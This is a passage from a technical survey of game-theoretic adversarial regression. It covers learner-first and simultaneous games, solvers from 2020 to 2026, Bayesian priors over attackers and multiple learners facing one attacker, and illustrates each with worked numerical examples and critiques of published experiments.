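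That second model is accurate only if the attack happens as expected. It would give an honest customer a wrong prediction, with a squared error of about 0.146.

The best coefficient also depends on the modification cost, and sometimes the learner should increase the coefficient. The table gives the solution for each λ, using the smaller coefficient where two are positive.

| Modification cost λ | Best θ for z = 0 | Cost | Best θ for z = 2 | Cost |
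|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.390 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.618 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.828 | 0 |
| 9 | 1.146 | 0 | 0.908 | 0 |

With λ = 4 and z = 0, the learner predicts 2 and the attacker halves the prediction to the true value, 1. Ridge regression cannot find this solution because it can only shrink the coefficient below 1. As λ grows further, the attack weakens and both columns approach 1. The zeros in the table are possible because there is only one data point. With many customers whose targets lie in different directions, one θ cannot offset every attack exactly.

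### Solvers from 2020 to 2026

Bishop and colleagues gave the first method that is guaranteed to find the global minimum. They wrote the induced cost as a fraction N/D, where

N = ‖αz + Xθ − (1 + α)y‖² and D = (1 + α)².

Their method guesses a value q for the lowest achievable cost and minimises N − qD. If the minimum is negative, some model has a cost below q, so the guess was too high. If it is positive, the guess was too low. The search starts with the interval from 0 to yᵀy, which is the cost of the model θ = 0, and halves it at each step. In the running example with z = 0, the interval runs from 0 to 1. The first guess, 0.5, is too high, and the second, 0.25, is the lowest achievable cost.

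Minimising N − qD is itself nonconvex because α must equal ‖θ‖²/λ. Bishop and colleagues handle this with the S-lemma, a theorem about pairs of quadratic functions. Under a mild condition, if one quadratic is nonnegative wherever the other is zero, then adding some multiple of the second to the first makes it nonnegative everywhere. The sum is nonnegative everywhere exactly when a matrix built from the unknowns has no negative eigenvalue, so each step becomes a semidefinite program, a convex problem with this kind of constraint.

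In Wang and colleagues' 2021 tests, the search needed about 30 semidefinite programs for each data set. They showed that one is enough. Their method treats q as an unknown instead of guessing it, and finds the largest q for which N − qD is never negative. They then rotated the coordinates so that the large matrix becomes almost diagonal, which reduces the problem to a second-order cone program, a type of convex problem that computers solve much faster. Most of its unknowns are auxiliary, and in effect it searches for a single number. The rotation requires computing all the eigenvalues and eigenvectors (a spectral decomposition) of a matrix with one more row than there are features.

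The spherical form avoids that decomposition, which becomes the bottleneck when there are many features. In 2022 Wang and colleagues solved the sphere problem with a Krylov method, which builds up the solution from the vectors g, Hg, H²g and so on. It only multiplies the data matrix by vectors, so zero entries add no computation. Getting within ε of the minimum objective value takes a number of operations roughly proportional to the number of nonzero entries divided by √ε. The researchers also tried a Newton-type method that moves along the surface of the sphere, but it can stop at a point that is not the global minimum.

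The newest solver, by Wei and colleagues, uses the alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM). It keeps two copies of r, one free and one on the sphere. In each round it updates the free copy by solving a linear system, moves the other copy to the nearest point on the sphere, and adds the gap between them to a running correction that pushes the copies together. The matrix in the linear system never changes, so the solver factorises it once and reuses the result.

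| Paper | Data points × features | Nonzero entries | Running time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2021 | 1,000 × 2,000 | All | Bisection 7,496; one semidefinite program 178; cone program 0.78 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | 5,000 × 10,000 | All | Cone program 95; Krylov 1.6 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | 15,000 × 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Cone program 991; Krylov 0.037 |
| Wei and colleagues, 2026 | 15,000 × 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Cone program 342; Krylov 1.35; ADMM 0.68 |
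| Wei and colleagues, 2026 | 90,000 × 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Cone program 490; Krylov 2.8; ADMM 9.0 |

All the data in the table are synthetic. The 2021 paper describes its cone program as more than 20,000 times faster than bisection, but that ratio leaves out the 0.405 seconds for the spectral decomposition. Including that time, the ratio is a little under 10,000. In the 2022 test on the sparse data, the decomposition took 912 of the cone program's 991 seconds.

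The 2026 comparison is harder to interpret. Wei and colleagues generated their data with the 2022 paper's code and ran the tests on a newer computer. The cone program ran about three times faster than in 2022, as one would expect, but the Krylov method ran about 36 times slower on data of the same size and sparsity. A difference in software or settings may be responsible. ADMM was twice as fast as the Krylov method on these data, but still about 18 times slower than the time published for the Krylov method in 2022. On denser data, with one entry in a hundred nonzero and the same 15,000 data points, ADMM took 63 seconds and the Krylov method took 6.5.

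Wei and colleagues also state that ADMM always ends at a global minimum, but their proof shows only that it ends at a stationary point, where small moves along the sphere do not change the objective to first order. In the running example with z = 0, the point θ̃ = −1, α̃ = 0 is stationary, yet its objective value of 2.25 is the highest on the circle. If ADMM starts exactly there, with its penalty parameter set to 10 and no initial correction, it never leaves. To guarantee a global minimum, the proof would also need the condition on the eigenvalues of H + νI, which a user can check after the run. On the wine, housing and insurance data, ADMM's final objective value matched that of the cone program to within one part in 10,000.

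These solvers find the best model for a given sample. Li and Liu (2024), in *Error Analysis of Spherically Constrained Least Squares Reformulation*, study how close the spherical method's model comes to the right one. They assume that a true coefficient vector θ₀ exists, that attackers respond to it, and that the true values equal the resulting predictions plus random noise. They also assume that the features, targets and noise are Gaussian, and that the number of features is a fixed fraction of the number of data points. They conclude that the distance between the computed θ and θ₀ tends to zero as the sample grows.

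The conclusion calls for caution for two reasons. First, in Li and Liu's model the true values depend on the falsified inputs, whereas a customer's real medical costs do not change when the customer lies on a form. Second, the conclusion is surprisingly strong. When λ is very large, the attackers change almost nothing, and the game is close to ordinary least squares. Under the same assumptions, however, the squared distance for ordinary least squares tends to σ²κ/(1 − κ) rather than zero, where σ² is the noise variance and κ is the ratio of features to data points. The conclusion is easier to accept when data points far outnumber features, because this limit is then close to zero.

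### Comparisons with ridge regression

Bishop and colleagues tested their method on the medical costs of 1,338 people. They used ten-fold cross-validation, simulating the attack on the held-out records and measuring the error there. For λ above 0.4, the game's solution was on average at least $45 more accurate than ridge regression when customers wanted a quote $100 below their true cost. When customers wanted $300 off, it was on average at least $120 more accurate for λ above 0.5. The 2011 method of Brückner and Scheffer, which guarantees only a local solution, gave erratic results at the higher values of λ.

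The simulated attack gives the learner information that it would not normally have. As the coefficients grow, each prediction approaches the customer's target, which is the true cost minus $100 or $300. A learner with a very long coefficient vector would therefore be wrong by only about that amount per person. The bills in the data range from $1,000 to $63,000, and a model with seven features is unlikely to be nearly that accurate on honest records. The simulated customers steer the predictions towards their true costs, which real customers seldom know in advance.

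The comparison also favours the game because the learner knows λ and the rule that sets the targets, and the simulated attackers follow both exactly. Ridge regression does not use this information. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of a correct model of the attacker, but does not test what happens when the model is wrong. Bishop and colleagues found that the advantage grew with λ up to 1, the largest value they tried, and attributed this to the attackers' more limited power. The trend cannot continue indefinitely, because at a very large λ the attack vanishes and the game's solution is ordinary least squares.

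In 2021 Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,599 red wines with 11 chemical measurements each. The producers of wines that scored below a threshold of 6 or 8 wanted the model to predict the threshold. Across 40 values of λ, bisection, the single semidefinite program and the cone program had the lowest average errors, ahead of ridge regression and the 2011 method. The three gave practically the same errors because they solve the same problem. These exact methods also did best on 52,397 blog posts, where the attacker wanted the model to predict 5 or 10 fewer comments than a post received. The cone program was about 1,000 times faster than bisection on the blog data.

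The earliest experiments used real emails and did not simulate an attack. Brückner and Scheffer trained spam filters on 400 old messages at a time and tested them on later mail from four collections. The filters were classifiers, which sort messages into two groups, and the game that the learner solved assigned the senders a logistic loss. In pairwise tests, the Stackelberg filter was significantly better than ordinary logistic regression 57 times and significantly worse 5 times. Against a filter based on simultaneous moves, the count was nearly even, at 16 to 14. The gain over ordinary filters was small on a collection that covered only a few months, and it shrank as the training sets grew. The senders had never seen the filters under test, so the results show that the Stackelberg filter worked better on mail that had changed over time, but not how spammers would have responded to it.

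### When the attacker has several equally good replies

With a positive modification cost, the attacker has exactly one best response, so the learner can predict it. If the cost is zero, the attacker may have many best responses. Suppose that in the running example the learner uses θ = 1, the modification cost is zero, and the attacker accepts any prediction between 0 and 0.5. Reporting x′ = 0.5 and reporting x′ = 0 serve the attacker equally well, but the learner's squared error is 0.25 for x′ = 0.5 and 1 for x′ = 0.

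An optimistic bilevel model assumes that the attacker breaks such ties in the learner's favour, and a pessimistic one assumes the opposite. If S(θ) is the set of the attacker's best responses and F(θ, X′) is the learner's cost, the pessimistic learner solves

min over θ of the max over X′ in S(θ) of F(θ, X′).

This is milder than preparing for a purely hostile attacker, because the maximum covers only the attacker's best replies. Brückner and Scheffer's original definition has this form. Under the conditions of their theorem, the attacker's best reply is unique in terms of the model's features, so the inner maximum is not needed.

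*Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* (Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho, 2025) applies the pessimistic form to linear regression. Its example is a homeowner who understates the distance to the nearest railway station to get a higher valuation. The attacker minimises (θᵀx′ − z)² with no penalty for changing the features, but the altered features must stay similar to the original ones, as measured by cosine similarity. The learner minimises its average squared error on a fixed set of clean rows plus its average squared error on *m* further rows that the simulated attacker may alter.

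The resulting problem is nonconvex, and Benfield and colleagues' algorithm looks for points that satisfy the first-order conditions for a local solution. They tested it on 4,898 wines and on 414 houses with 6 features each. In the test data, some sellers aimed for a value two standard deviations above the true one. Errors were lowest with a minimum cosine of 0.95 and only one alterable row for the wines and two for the houses. With many more alterable rows, the error rose to about that of plain linear regression. Benfield and colleagues conclude that a learner who overestimates the attacker loses accuracy.

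They also compared how far the simulated attacker moved each feature. In the housing data, it changed the distance to the station most, and the transaction date and longitude least. They read a small change as a sign that a feature is easy to exploit. But if the attacker is penalised for squared changes, its best response is to move each feature in proportion to its coefficient, so a small change can instead mean that the feature hardly affects the prediction.

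The pessimistic assumption itself probably did not produce the gains. When the attacker can reach its target exactly, all of its best responses lead to the same prediction, z, so the learner's squared error is always (z − y)². The limit on the cosine does little to keep targets out of reach, because it restricts the direction of the feature vector but not its length. A seller who doubles every feature doubles the prediction and leaves the cosine at 1. If the clean prediction and the target are both positive, the seller can always reach the target by rescaling the features. Among models with positive clean predictions, the alterable rows then add the same amount to the learner's loss whatever θ is, and the exact solution is the ordinary fit to the clean rows. The improvement that Benfield and colleagues measured probably depends on where their algorithm stops. Limiting the distance between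 the original and altered features would constrain the seller more effectively, as would a positive penalty for altering them, which also makes the attacker's best response unique.

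## When both sides choose at once or the attacker's aim is uncertain

An insurer can keep its pricing formula private and make customers fill in the form before they see a quote. Neither side then sees the other's choice before making its own, so they play the simultaneous game. As in the learner-first game, the attacker alters future inputs, and the learner simulates those changes on its clean training data.

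Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, point out that the right game depends on the application. The learner-first game fits better if the attacker can learn about the model before acting. They treat the contest as the simultaneous game played repeatedly if the learner keeps refitting on the attacker's latest data. Brückner (2012), in *Prediction Games*, also studies a learner who moves last, fitting the model after seeing the altered inputs but not their true values. That turns the game into a statistical problem called covariate shift, in which the inputs in use follow a different distribution from the training inputs.

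### Two best responses and a fixed point

If the learner expects the altered inputs X′, its best response is ordinary ridge regression on them:

θ = (X′ᵀX′ + μI)⁻¹X′ᵀy.

If the attacker expects the model θ, its best response for each row is the one derived earlier:

x′ = x + θ(z − θᵀx)/(λ + ‖θ‖²).

A Nash equilibrium is a pair (θ, X′) that satisfies both equations. Substituting the second equation into the first gives a rule that maps one θ to another. The equilibrium values of θ are the fixed points of this rule, the values it leaves unchanged.

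The learner treats X′ as given when it fits θ, whereas in the learner-first game it accounts for how X′ would change with θ.

The running example has x = y = λ = 1. With z = 0 and a ridge penalty of μ = 1, the two equations become

θ = x′/(x′² + 1) and x′ = 1/(1 + θ²).

Plain ridge regression on the clean input gives θ = 0.5. The attacker's reply to that is x′ = 0.8, the learner's reply to 0.8 is θ ≈ 0.4878, and the next two values of θ are 0.4888 and 0.4887. Each round reverses the sign of the remaining error and makes it about 12 times smaller. The process settles at θ ≈ 0.4887 and x′ ≈ 0.8072. There is no other equilibrium, because eliminating x′ leaves

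θ⁵ + 2θ³ − θ² + 2θ − 1 = 0,

whose left side rises with θ everywhere and so crosses zero only once.

The table compares three learners, each facing an attacker who gives the best response to the learner's actual model.

| Learner | θ | Altered input x′ | Squared error | Ridge penalty | Total cost | Total cost if nobody alters x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits first | 0.4038 | 0.8598 | 0.4261 | 0.1631 | 0.5892 | 0.5185 |
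| Nash | 0.4887 | 0.8072 | 0.3666 | 0.2389 | 0.6055 | 0.5003 |
| Plain ridge | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.5 |

### Why committing first costs less

Committing first never leaves the learner worse off than a Nash equilibrium does, because the learner could commit to the Nash coefficient and the attacker would give the Nash reply. Usually the learner can do better. At θ = 0.4887, a small change in θ barely changes the learner's cost if x′ stays fixed. But if the attacker sees the change, a smaller θ gives the attacker less leverage, so x′ stays closer to 1. Reducing θ by 0.01 from this point lowers the learner's cost by about 0.004.

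The attacker also gains when the learner commits first. Its cost falls from 0.193 at the Nash equilibrium to 0.140, because the smaller coefficient already brings the prediction closer to the attacker's target of 0.

When z = 2, the ranking is the same, with costs of 0.285 for committing first, 0.286 for Nash and 0.290 for plain ridge. This time the learner who commits first picks a larger coefficient than at the Nash equilibrium, 0.466 instead of 0.452. This helps the learner because the prediction is too low and a larger θ leads this attacker to raise x′ further.

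The ranking is by total cost. On squared error alone, the order for z = 0 is reversed and plain ridge does best. Compared with plain ridge, committing first lowers the ridge penalty by 0.087 but raises the squared error by 0.066. Whether the lower total is a real gain depends on what the penalty represents. If the learner uses it only to stabilise the fit and ultimately cares about prediction error, the lower total is no benefit here.

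The Nash model does not always beat plain ridge either. With μ = 0.01 and z = 0, the equilibrium is at θ ≈ 4.18 and x′ ≈ 0.054, and the learner's regularised loss is 0.774. Plain ridge uses θ ≈ 0.990, and its loss is only 0.260 against an attacker who responds to that model. With such a weak penalty, the learner responds to a smaller input by raising θ. The larger θ makes the prediction more sensitive to the input, so the attacker shrinks the input further. The Nash model is better only if the attacker expects it. If the attacker supplies 0.054 regardless of the model, the loss under plain ridge is 0.906.

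### When an equilibrium exists and is unique

If μ is zero in the same example, there is no equilibrium. The learner's best reply is θ = 1/x′ and the attacker's is x′ = 1/(1 + θ²), so an equilibrium would require θ = 1 + θ², which has no real solution. Starting from θ = 1, successive best replies raise θ to 2, 5, 26 and then 677. Capping θ at 10 produces an equilibrium at the cap, but its squared error is 0.81, compared with 0.25 when the learner commits first. Some games in which the learner filters out suspicious data also have no pure-strategy equilibrium.

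Brückner and colleagues give six conditions, listed in the table, that together ensure exactly one equilibrium exists. The first three are enough to ensure at least one.

| Condition | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Both losses are convex and twice continuously differentiable in the prediction | A hostile attacker whose loss is the learner's with the sign reversed; a loss that records only whether a filter blocked a message; absolute error |
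| Both penalties are smooth and strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards at no less than some fixed rate in every direction | Least squares without a penalty; the lasso; an attacker who alters data at no cost |
| The permitted coefficients and inputs form closed, bounded and convex sets | Unlimited coefficients or alterations; yes-or-no features |
| The two losses have the same curvature at every prediction | A learner with squared loss facing an attacker who simply wants the lowest prediction, whose loss is a straight line |
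| The two penalties are strong enough in combination | A weakly penalised learner facing an attacker who can alter data cheaply |
| The two sides give each data point the same weight, or the penalty for altering one point does not depend on changes to the others | An attacker with its own priorities who gets a discount for altering many records in the same way |

Brückner and colleagues call equal curvature a crucial restriction. Two squared losses satisfy it because both have a second derivative of 2. For binary features, Brückner and colleagues suggest letting the simulated attacker use intermediate values. The learner will then usually be more defensive than necessary, but less so than if it assumed the worst case.

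The fifth condition takes a simple form for squared costs. Let m be the midpoint between the true value y and the target z at a data point, and let D be the greatest distance between m and any prediction that the permitted choices could produce, over all *n* data points. With equal weights, the condition is

μλ > nD².

The factor *n* is less severe than it looks, because a learner who sums squared errors has to raise μ in proportion to *n* anyway to keep the penalty's relative influence constant.

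The midpoint appears because of the way the two players' incentives interact. Take one data point with one feature, and write p = θx′ for the prediction. Differentiating each player's cost with respect to its own choice, and then with respect to both choices, gives (after dividing by 2) the matrix

[x′² + μ, 2p − y; 2p − z, θ² + λ],

where the semicolon separates the rows. There is at most one equilibrium if the symmetric part of this matrix, the average of the matrix and its transpose, has only positive eigenvalues at every permitted pair of choices. The symmetric part is the sum of

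[x′², θx′; θx′, θ²] and [μ, p − m; p − m, λ].

The first of these never has a negative eigenvalue. The second has two positive eigenvalues exactly when μλ > (p − m)². In the running example with z = 0 and μ = 1, suppose θ and x′ must both lie between 0 and 1. Then predictions also lie between 0 and 1, and m and D are both 0.5, so μλ = 1 exceeds D² = 0.25.

For squared costs, the slope of the loss grows with the error, so D and the required penalties grow as the limits on θ and x′ widen. The slope of a logistic loss never exceeds 1 in size, and Brückner and colleagues' condition for logistic regression does not depend on these limits. With equal weights, it requires only that the product of the two penalty weights, in their scaling, be at least 1.

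The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In tests on email data, Brückner and colleagues restarted their algorithms from random points. All runs reached the same equilibrium when the penalties met the bound or fell short of it by a factor of up to four. With weaker penalties, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria.

These conditions replaced the weaker ones in an earlier theorem. In 2009, Brückner and Scheffer stated in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* that the equilibrium is unique if the losses are convex and smooth, and one rises with the prediction while the other falls. Kanzow found an error in the proof. The proof split a matrix into two parts, showed that each part had eigenvalues with positive real parts, and concluded that the sum did too. This does not follow, because the matrices [1, 10; 0, 1] and [1, 0; 10, 1] have no eigenvalue other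 than 1, but their sum has an eigenvalue of −8.

### When a learner should not play the Nash strategy

The three conditions for playing the Nash strategy safely, from the 2011 paper by Brückner and Scheffer, can each fail, with different risks.

**Several equilibria.** With z = 2 and μ = 0.1, the running example has three.

| θ | x′ | Prediction | Learner's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.595 | 1.617 | 0.963 | 0.037 |
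| −1.309 | −0.596 | 0.780 | 0.220 |
| −0.536 | −0.055 | 0.030 | 0.970 |

If the learner plays its part of the first equilibrium and the attacker plays its part of the second, the prediction is −0.355 and the learner's cost is 1.87. A learner who always predicted zero would have a cost of only 1. Repeated best responses lead to the first equilibrium from θ = 0.9 and to the second from θ = −2, so the outcome depends on the starting point. The two extra equilibria disappear when μ exceeds about 0.33 or when x′ cannot be negative, as with a floor area. Realistic limits on the data can therefore remove them, as a stronger penalty does.

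**An attacker who can probe the model.** Suppose the equilibrium is unique and the learner uses the Nash coefficient of 0.4887. An attacker who discovers this coefficient will choose x′ = 0.8072, the same value it would have chosen without probing. The learner's cost stays at 0.6055, but the learner could have lowered it to 0.5892 by choosing a model with the attacker's reply in mind. With several equilibria, probing can help the learner, because an attacker who sees θ = 0.595 will not play its part of a different equilibrium.

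Some attackers do nothing instead of optimising. In the running example with z = 0 and μ = 1, the Nash model's loss is then 0.5003 instead of 0.5, a trivial difference. The difference was larger in one of the email experiments of Brückner and colleagues. They measured filters by the F-measure, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged messages that are spam with the share of spam that the filter catches. They also computed an equilibrium attack and applied it to the emails.

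| Email collection | Ordinary filter, no attack | Nash filter, no attack | Ordinary filter, attack | Nash filter, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |

If senders either did nothing or played the equilibrium, the Nash filter would have the higher expected score on the provider's emails only if the probability of an attack exceeded about 72%. On the mailing lists, the threshold would be about 14%. The filters in the table are logistic regression classifiers, but the trade-off is the same for linear regression.

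Other attackers want to do harm even at their own expense. For an attacker whose loss is exactly the opposite of the learner's, the 2009 paper by Brückner and Scheffer proves that a unique Nash equilibrium, if there is one, also solves a zero-sum game in which the learner counts the attacker's spending as its own gain. In the running example with μ = 1, the learner therefore minimises the hostile attacker's payoff from the earlier formula plus the ridge penalty, which comes to

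(1 − θ)/(1 + θ) + θ².

The minimum is at θ ≈ 0.466, and the attacker lowers x′ to about 0.682. The learner's actual cost, without credit for the attacker's spending, is 0.682. A learner who wrongly expected an attacker with z = 0 and used θ ≈ 0.489 would have a cost of 0.690, so mistaking the attacker's motive raises the cost only slightly here.

In pairwise tests on real later emails from the four collections, Brückner and colleagues found Nash logistic regression significantly better than ordinary logistic regression 59 times and significantly worse 5 times. As with the Stackelberg filters, the advantage shrank with larger training samples, and one of their two algorithms took up to 150 times as long as ordinary training. They could not estimate the senders' modification cost from past data, because changing it affected accuracy on later emails but made almost no difference on the most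 recent training emails. They had to fix it at a value that had worked reasonably well across many settings.

### A prior over the attacker's aims

A learner that does not know the modification cost can describe its uncertainty with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values. *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems* (Großhans, Sawade and colleagues, 2013) builds on this idea with a game in which the attacker knows its own aims and the learner has only a prior over them.

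Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, set out the model with squared costs. The attacker minimises

Σ cᵢ(θᵀx′ᵢ − zᵢ)² + ‖X′ − X‖²,

where the weight cᵢ measures how much it cares about hitting the target at data point *i*. The learner knows the targets and has a prior over the weights. The attacker's best response is the familiar formula with λ = 1/cᵢ. An honest customer has a weight of zero, so the attack probability β used earlier is a simple prior with some of its probability at c = 0.

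At a Bayesian equilibrium, each possible type of attacker gives its best response to θ, and θ minimises the learner's expected cost over the types. When the learner gives all data points equal weight, its best response is

θ = (E[X′ᵀX′] + μI)⁻¹E[X′]ᵀy,

where E denotes the average over the prior. With one data point and one feature, E[x′²] equals the squared mean of x′ plus its variance. The variance therefore adds to μ, and uncertainty about the attacker acts as an extra ridge penalty.

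The same equation covers uncertainty about the target. Suppose that in the running example, with μ = λ = 1, the attacker's target is 0 or 2 with equal probability. A learner who treats the average target, 1, as certain gets a Nash coefficient of 0.492. The coefficient at the Bayesian equilibrium is smaller, 0.464, because the variance of x′ adds 0.146 to the penalty. If each attacker type responds to the learner's actual model, the expected cost is 0.441 with the smaller coefficient and 0.447 with the larger one.

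Großhans and colleagues characterise when the Bayesian equilibrium is unique. According to Guo and colleagues, their conditions apply to quadratic costs and assume that the average weight E[cᵢ] is finite. A calculation like the earlier one with the two-by-two matrix shows why the average matters. For one data point with a known target, the equilibrium is unique if

μ > E[c]D².

If some attackers care so intensely about their targets that the average weight is infinite, no finite ridge penalty satisfies this inequality.

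In experiments, Großhans and colleagues compared the Bayesian strategy with the Nash strategy, ordinary linear regression and the minimax strategy, which minimises the learner's loss under the most damaging attack. The Nash strategy is the special case of the Bayesian strategy in which the prior puts all its probability on one set of attacker aims.

### Variational inequalities and other convex costs

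Guo and colleagues extend the uniqueness result from quadratic costs to other smooth convex costs, such as the logistic loss, with the help of variational inequalities. A variational inequality asks for a point r* in a permitted set such that

g(r*)ᵀ(r − r*) ≥ 0 for every permitted r,

where g is a given function that assigns a vector to each point. If g is the gradient of a convex cost, the inequality means that no permitted move from r* leads downhill. For example, the lowest value of θ² between 1 and 3 is at θ = 1. The gradient there is 2 and not zero, but every permitted move increases θ, so 2(θ − 1) is never negative.

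In a game, r contains both players' choices, and g contains the gradient of each player's cost with respect to its own choice. If each player's cost is convex in its own choice, the solutions of the variational inequality are exactly the equilibria. Brückner and colleagues had already used this form to compute Nash equilibria. In the Bayesian game, the attacker's strategy is a function that assigns altered data to every possible set of weights, so a continuous prior gives the problem infinitely many unknowns. With *K* possible sets of weights, *n* data points and *k* features, the problem has *k* + *nkK* unknowns.

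Uniqueness follows if g is strictly monotone, which means that

(g(r) − g(s))ᵀ(r − s) > 0 for any two different points r and s.

If r and s were both solutions, then g(r)ᵀ(s − r) and g(s)ᵀ(r − s) would both be at least zero. Adding them would show that the expression above is at most zero, a contradiction. Guo and colleagues prove that a Bayesian equilibrium exists and is unique if g is also continuous and the permitted choices form a compact convex set. For unbounded choices, they replace compactness with a condition on how g grows.

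Smooth convex costs do not guarantee a unique equilibrium without monotonicity. In the example with three equilibria, each player's cost is smooth and strictly convex in that player's own choice. A learner relying on the theorem has to check how the two players' costs interact, as in the simultaneous game without a prior.

Guo and colleagues give two algorithms that converge to the equilibrium when it is unique, one for general priors and one for a finite number of attacker types. The second updates the strategy of one randomly drawn type at each step, so the time per step does not grow with the number of types. After t steps, its expected squared distance from the equilibrium is at most proportional to 1/t.

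Their experiments use neither algorithm. For an attacker with squared costs, they substitute the attacker's best response into the learner's expected cost and minimise the result over θ. This gives the learner-first solution averaged over the prior, because the learner takes into account how the altered data will change with θ. They incorrectly describe it as the Bayesian equilibrium. If the prior puts all its probability on c = 1, their formula gives 0.4038 in the running example with z = 0 and μ = 1, whereas the equilibrium is at 0.4887.

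They tested this method on Spambase, which contains 4,601 emails, treating the spam label as a number to predict. In each of ten repetitions they drew 500 emails for training and 500 for testing. They computed an equilibrium on each set, took the learner's model from the training equilibrium and used the test equilibrium to alter the test emails, with weights drawn from the prior. Their method had lower errors than ridge regression, the Nash strategy and the fixed-point algorithm of Großhans and colleagues. Ridge regression and the Nash strategy did fairly well when the prior's variance was small but poorly when it was large.

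The comparison supports planning for a range of attackers when their aims vary widely. The new method and the fixed-point algorithm solve different problems, so the comparison does not show that the new method finds the Bayesian equilibrium more accurately. The learner also knew the exact prior from which the experimenters drew the attacker's weights, an advantage a real insurer or email provider would not have.

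## One attacker facing several learners trained on the same data

A customer who fills in one form on a price-comparison site sends the same answers to every insurer on it, and so cannot tailor a false answer to each insurer's pricing formula. Spammers and malware writers face a similar constraint when they send one template to many organisations.

*Adversarial Regression with Multiple Learners*, by Tong, Yu, Alfeld and Vorobeychik, models this situation for linear regression. Several learners fit models to the same training data and commit to them simultaneously. One attacker then sees all the models and alters the test inputs, leaving the training data clean.

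### One alteration for every learner

Let *n* now stand for the number of learners (not data points, as before), and let θ₁, …, θₙ be their models. The attacker has one target for each data point and wants every learner's prediction to be close to it. It chooses a single altered matrix X′ to minimise

Σᵢ‖X′θᵢ − z‖² + λ‖X′ − X‖².

Setting the gradient with respect to X′ to zero gives

Σᵢ(X′θᵢ − z)θᵢᵀ + λ(X′ − X) = 0.

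Collecting the terms that contain X′ on the left turns this into X′(λI + Σᵢθᵢθᵢᵀ) = λX + zΣᵢθᵢᵀ. The matrix in brackets is invertible because λ is positive, so the attacker's best response is

X* = (λX + zΣᵢθᵢᵀ)(λI + Σᵢθᵢθᵢᵀ)⁻¹.

With one learner, this is the reply derived earlier. With several, the zero-gradient condition for a single row says that

x′ − x = (1/λ)Σᵢ(z − θᵢᵀx′)θᵢ.

The attacker moves the input along a weighted sum of the learners' coefficient vectors, giving the most weight to the learners whose predictions are still furthest from the target.

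If all the learners use the same θ, the formula reduces to the single-learner reply with λ/*n* in place of λ. The attacker is penalised once for a change that works *n* times, so five identical learners face an attacker five times as strong. In the running example, where x = y = λ = 1, an attacker with target z = 0 lowers the prediction of a single learner with θ = 1 to 1/2. It lowers the predictions of five such learners to 1/6, and each learner's squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.69. (The paper does not use this example, and the later calculations with it are not from the paper either.)

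When the learners' coefficient vectors are at right angles, each learner's predictions move exactly as far as they would if it faced the attacker alone. Suppose that two features are near-duplicates and λ = 1. If two insurers both use θ = (1, 0), the target gets a weight of 2/3 in their predictions. If one uses (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), their predictions on clean data hardly differ, but the weight on the target falls to 1/2. The insurers can get the same protection with identical models if both spread the coefficient evenly and use (0.5, 0.5), as ridge regression tends to do with near-duplicate features. The weight is then also 1/2.

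### The game among the learners

Because the attacker's reply is a formula, the learners can substitute it into their costs. Learner *i* then has the cost

cᵢ = (1 − β)‖Xθᵢ − y‖² + β‖X*θᵢ − y‖²,

where β is the probability that the attacker has altered a given input. X* depends on everybody's model, so each learner's choice affects the others. The paper's first theorem states that the learners' models form an equilibrium of the original game exactly when they form a Nash equilibrium of the game with these costs. The learners have no ridge penalty of their own. The paper assumes that they all know β, λ and z, that they choose from the same bounded convex set of models, and that no feature is a linear combination of the others.

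This exact game can behave badly. Take two learners in the running example with z = 0 and β = 1. The attacker's reply is x′ = 1/(1 + θ₁² + θ₂²), and learner 1 predicts θ₁/(1 + θ₁² + θ₂²). That prediction is always below the true value of 1, so the learner wants it as high as possible, and the best choice is

θ₁ = √(1 + θ₂²).

Each learner's best response is therefore a larger coefficient than the other's, so no pair of finite coefficients is an equilibrium. The paper assumes that coefficients come from a bounded set, which gives an equilibrium only at the boundary. If coefficients cannot exceed 10, both learners choose 10, the attacker shrinks the input to about 0.005, and each learner's squared error is 0.90. If the learners could agree on a common coefficient, they would choose 0.71 and each have a squared error of 0.42. A larger coefficient raises a learner's own prediction but also leads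 the attacker to shrink the input more, which lowers the other learner's prediction too.

When the target is z = 2, there is no race. If both learners choose θ = 0.5, the attacker raises x to 2 and both predictions are exactly right. The predictions are also exactly right if both learners choose θ = −1, so the exact game has at least two equilibria for this target.

With a ridge penalty, the game can have an equilibrium. For two learners with μ = 1 and z = 0, there is one at θ = 0.400. The table compares it with the best common coefficient and with the outcome when each learner fits ridge regression to the altered inputs, ignoring its own model's effect on them.

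| How the two learners choose | θ | Each learner's cost, including the ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| They agree on a common model | 0.350 | 0.639 |
| Each anticipates the attacker's reply to its own model | 0.400 | 0.646 |
| Each takes the altered inputs as given | 0.469 | 0.674 |

Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, draw the same distinction for a much wider class of problems. In performative prediction, a learner's deployed model changes the data it later encounters. Their examples include colleges whose applicants adjust their profiles to the admission rules, and route-planning apps whose recommendations affect traffic. A set of models is performatively stable if each model is the best for the data that the whole set produces, taking those data as given. In a Nash equilibrium, each learner also allows for its own effect on the data. Under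 smoothness and convexity conditions, Narang and colleagues show that exactly one stable set exists and that repeated retraining finds it. They can find Nash equilibria efficiently only when the game is monotone, the property that also gave uniqueness in the Bayesian game.

Their theory takes the rule for how the population reacts as given and leaves a joint analysis of learners and strategic users to future work. The regression game supplies such a rule for one special case, derived from an attacker's costs. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the general connection, treating Stackelberg games as a special case of performative prediction. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends stability from one set of models to a probability distribution over sets, such as an even mixture of the sets the learners deployed over many rounds.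 This definition applies even if the learners never settle on fixed models.

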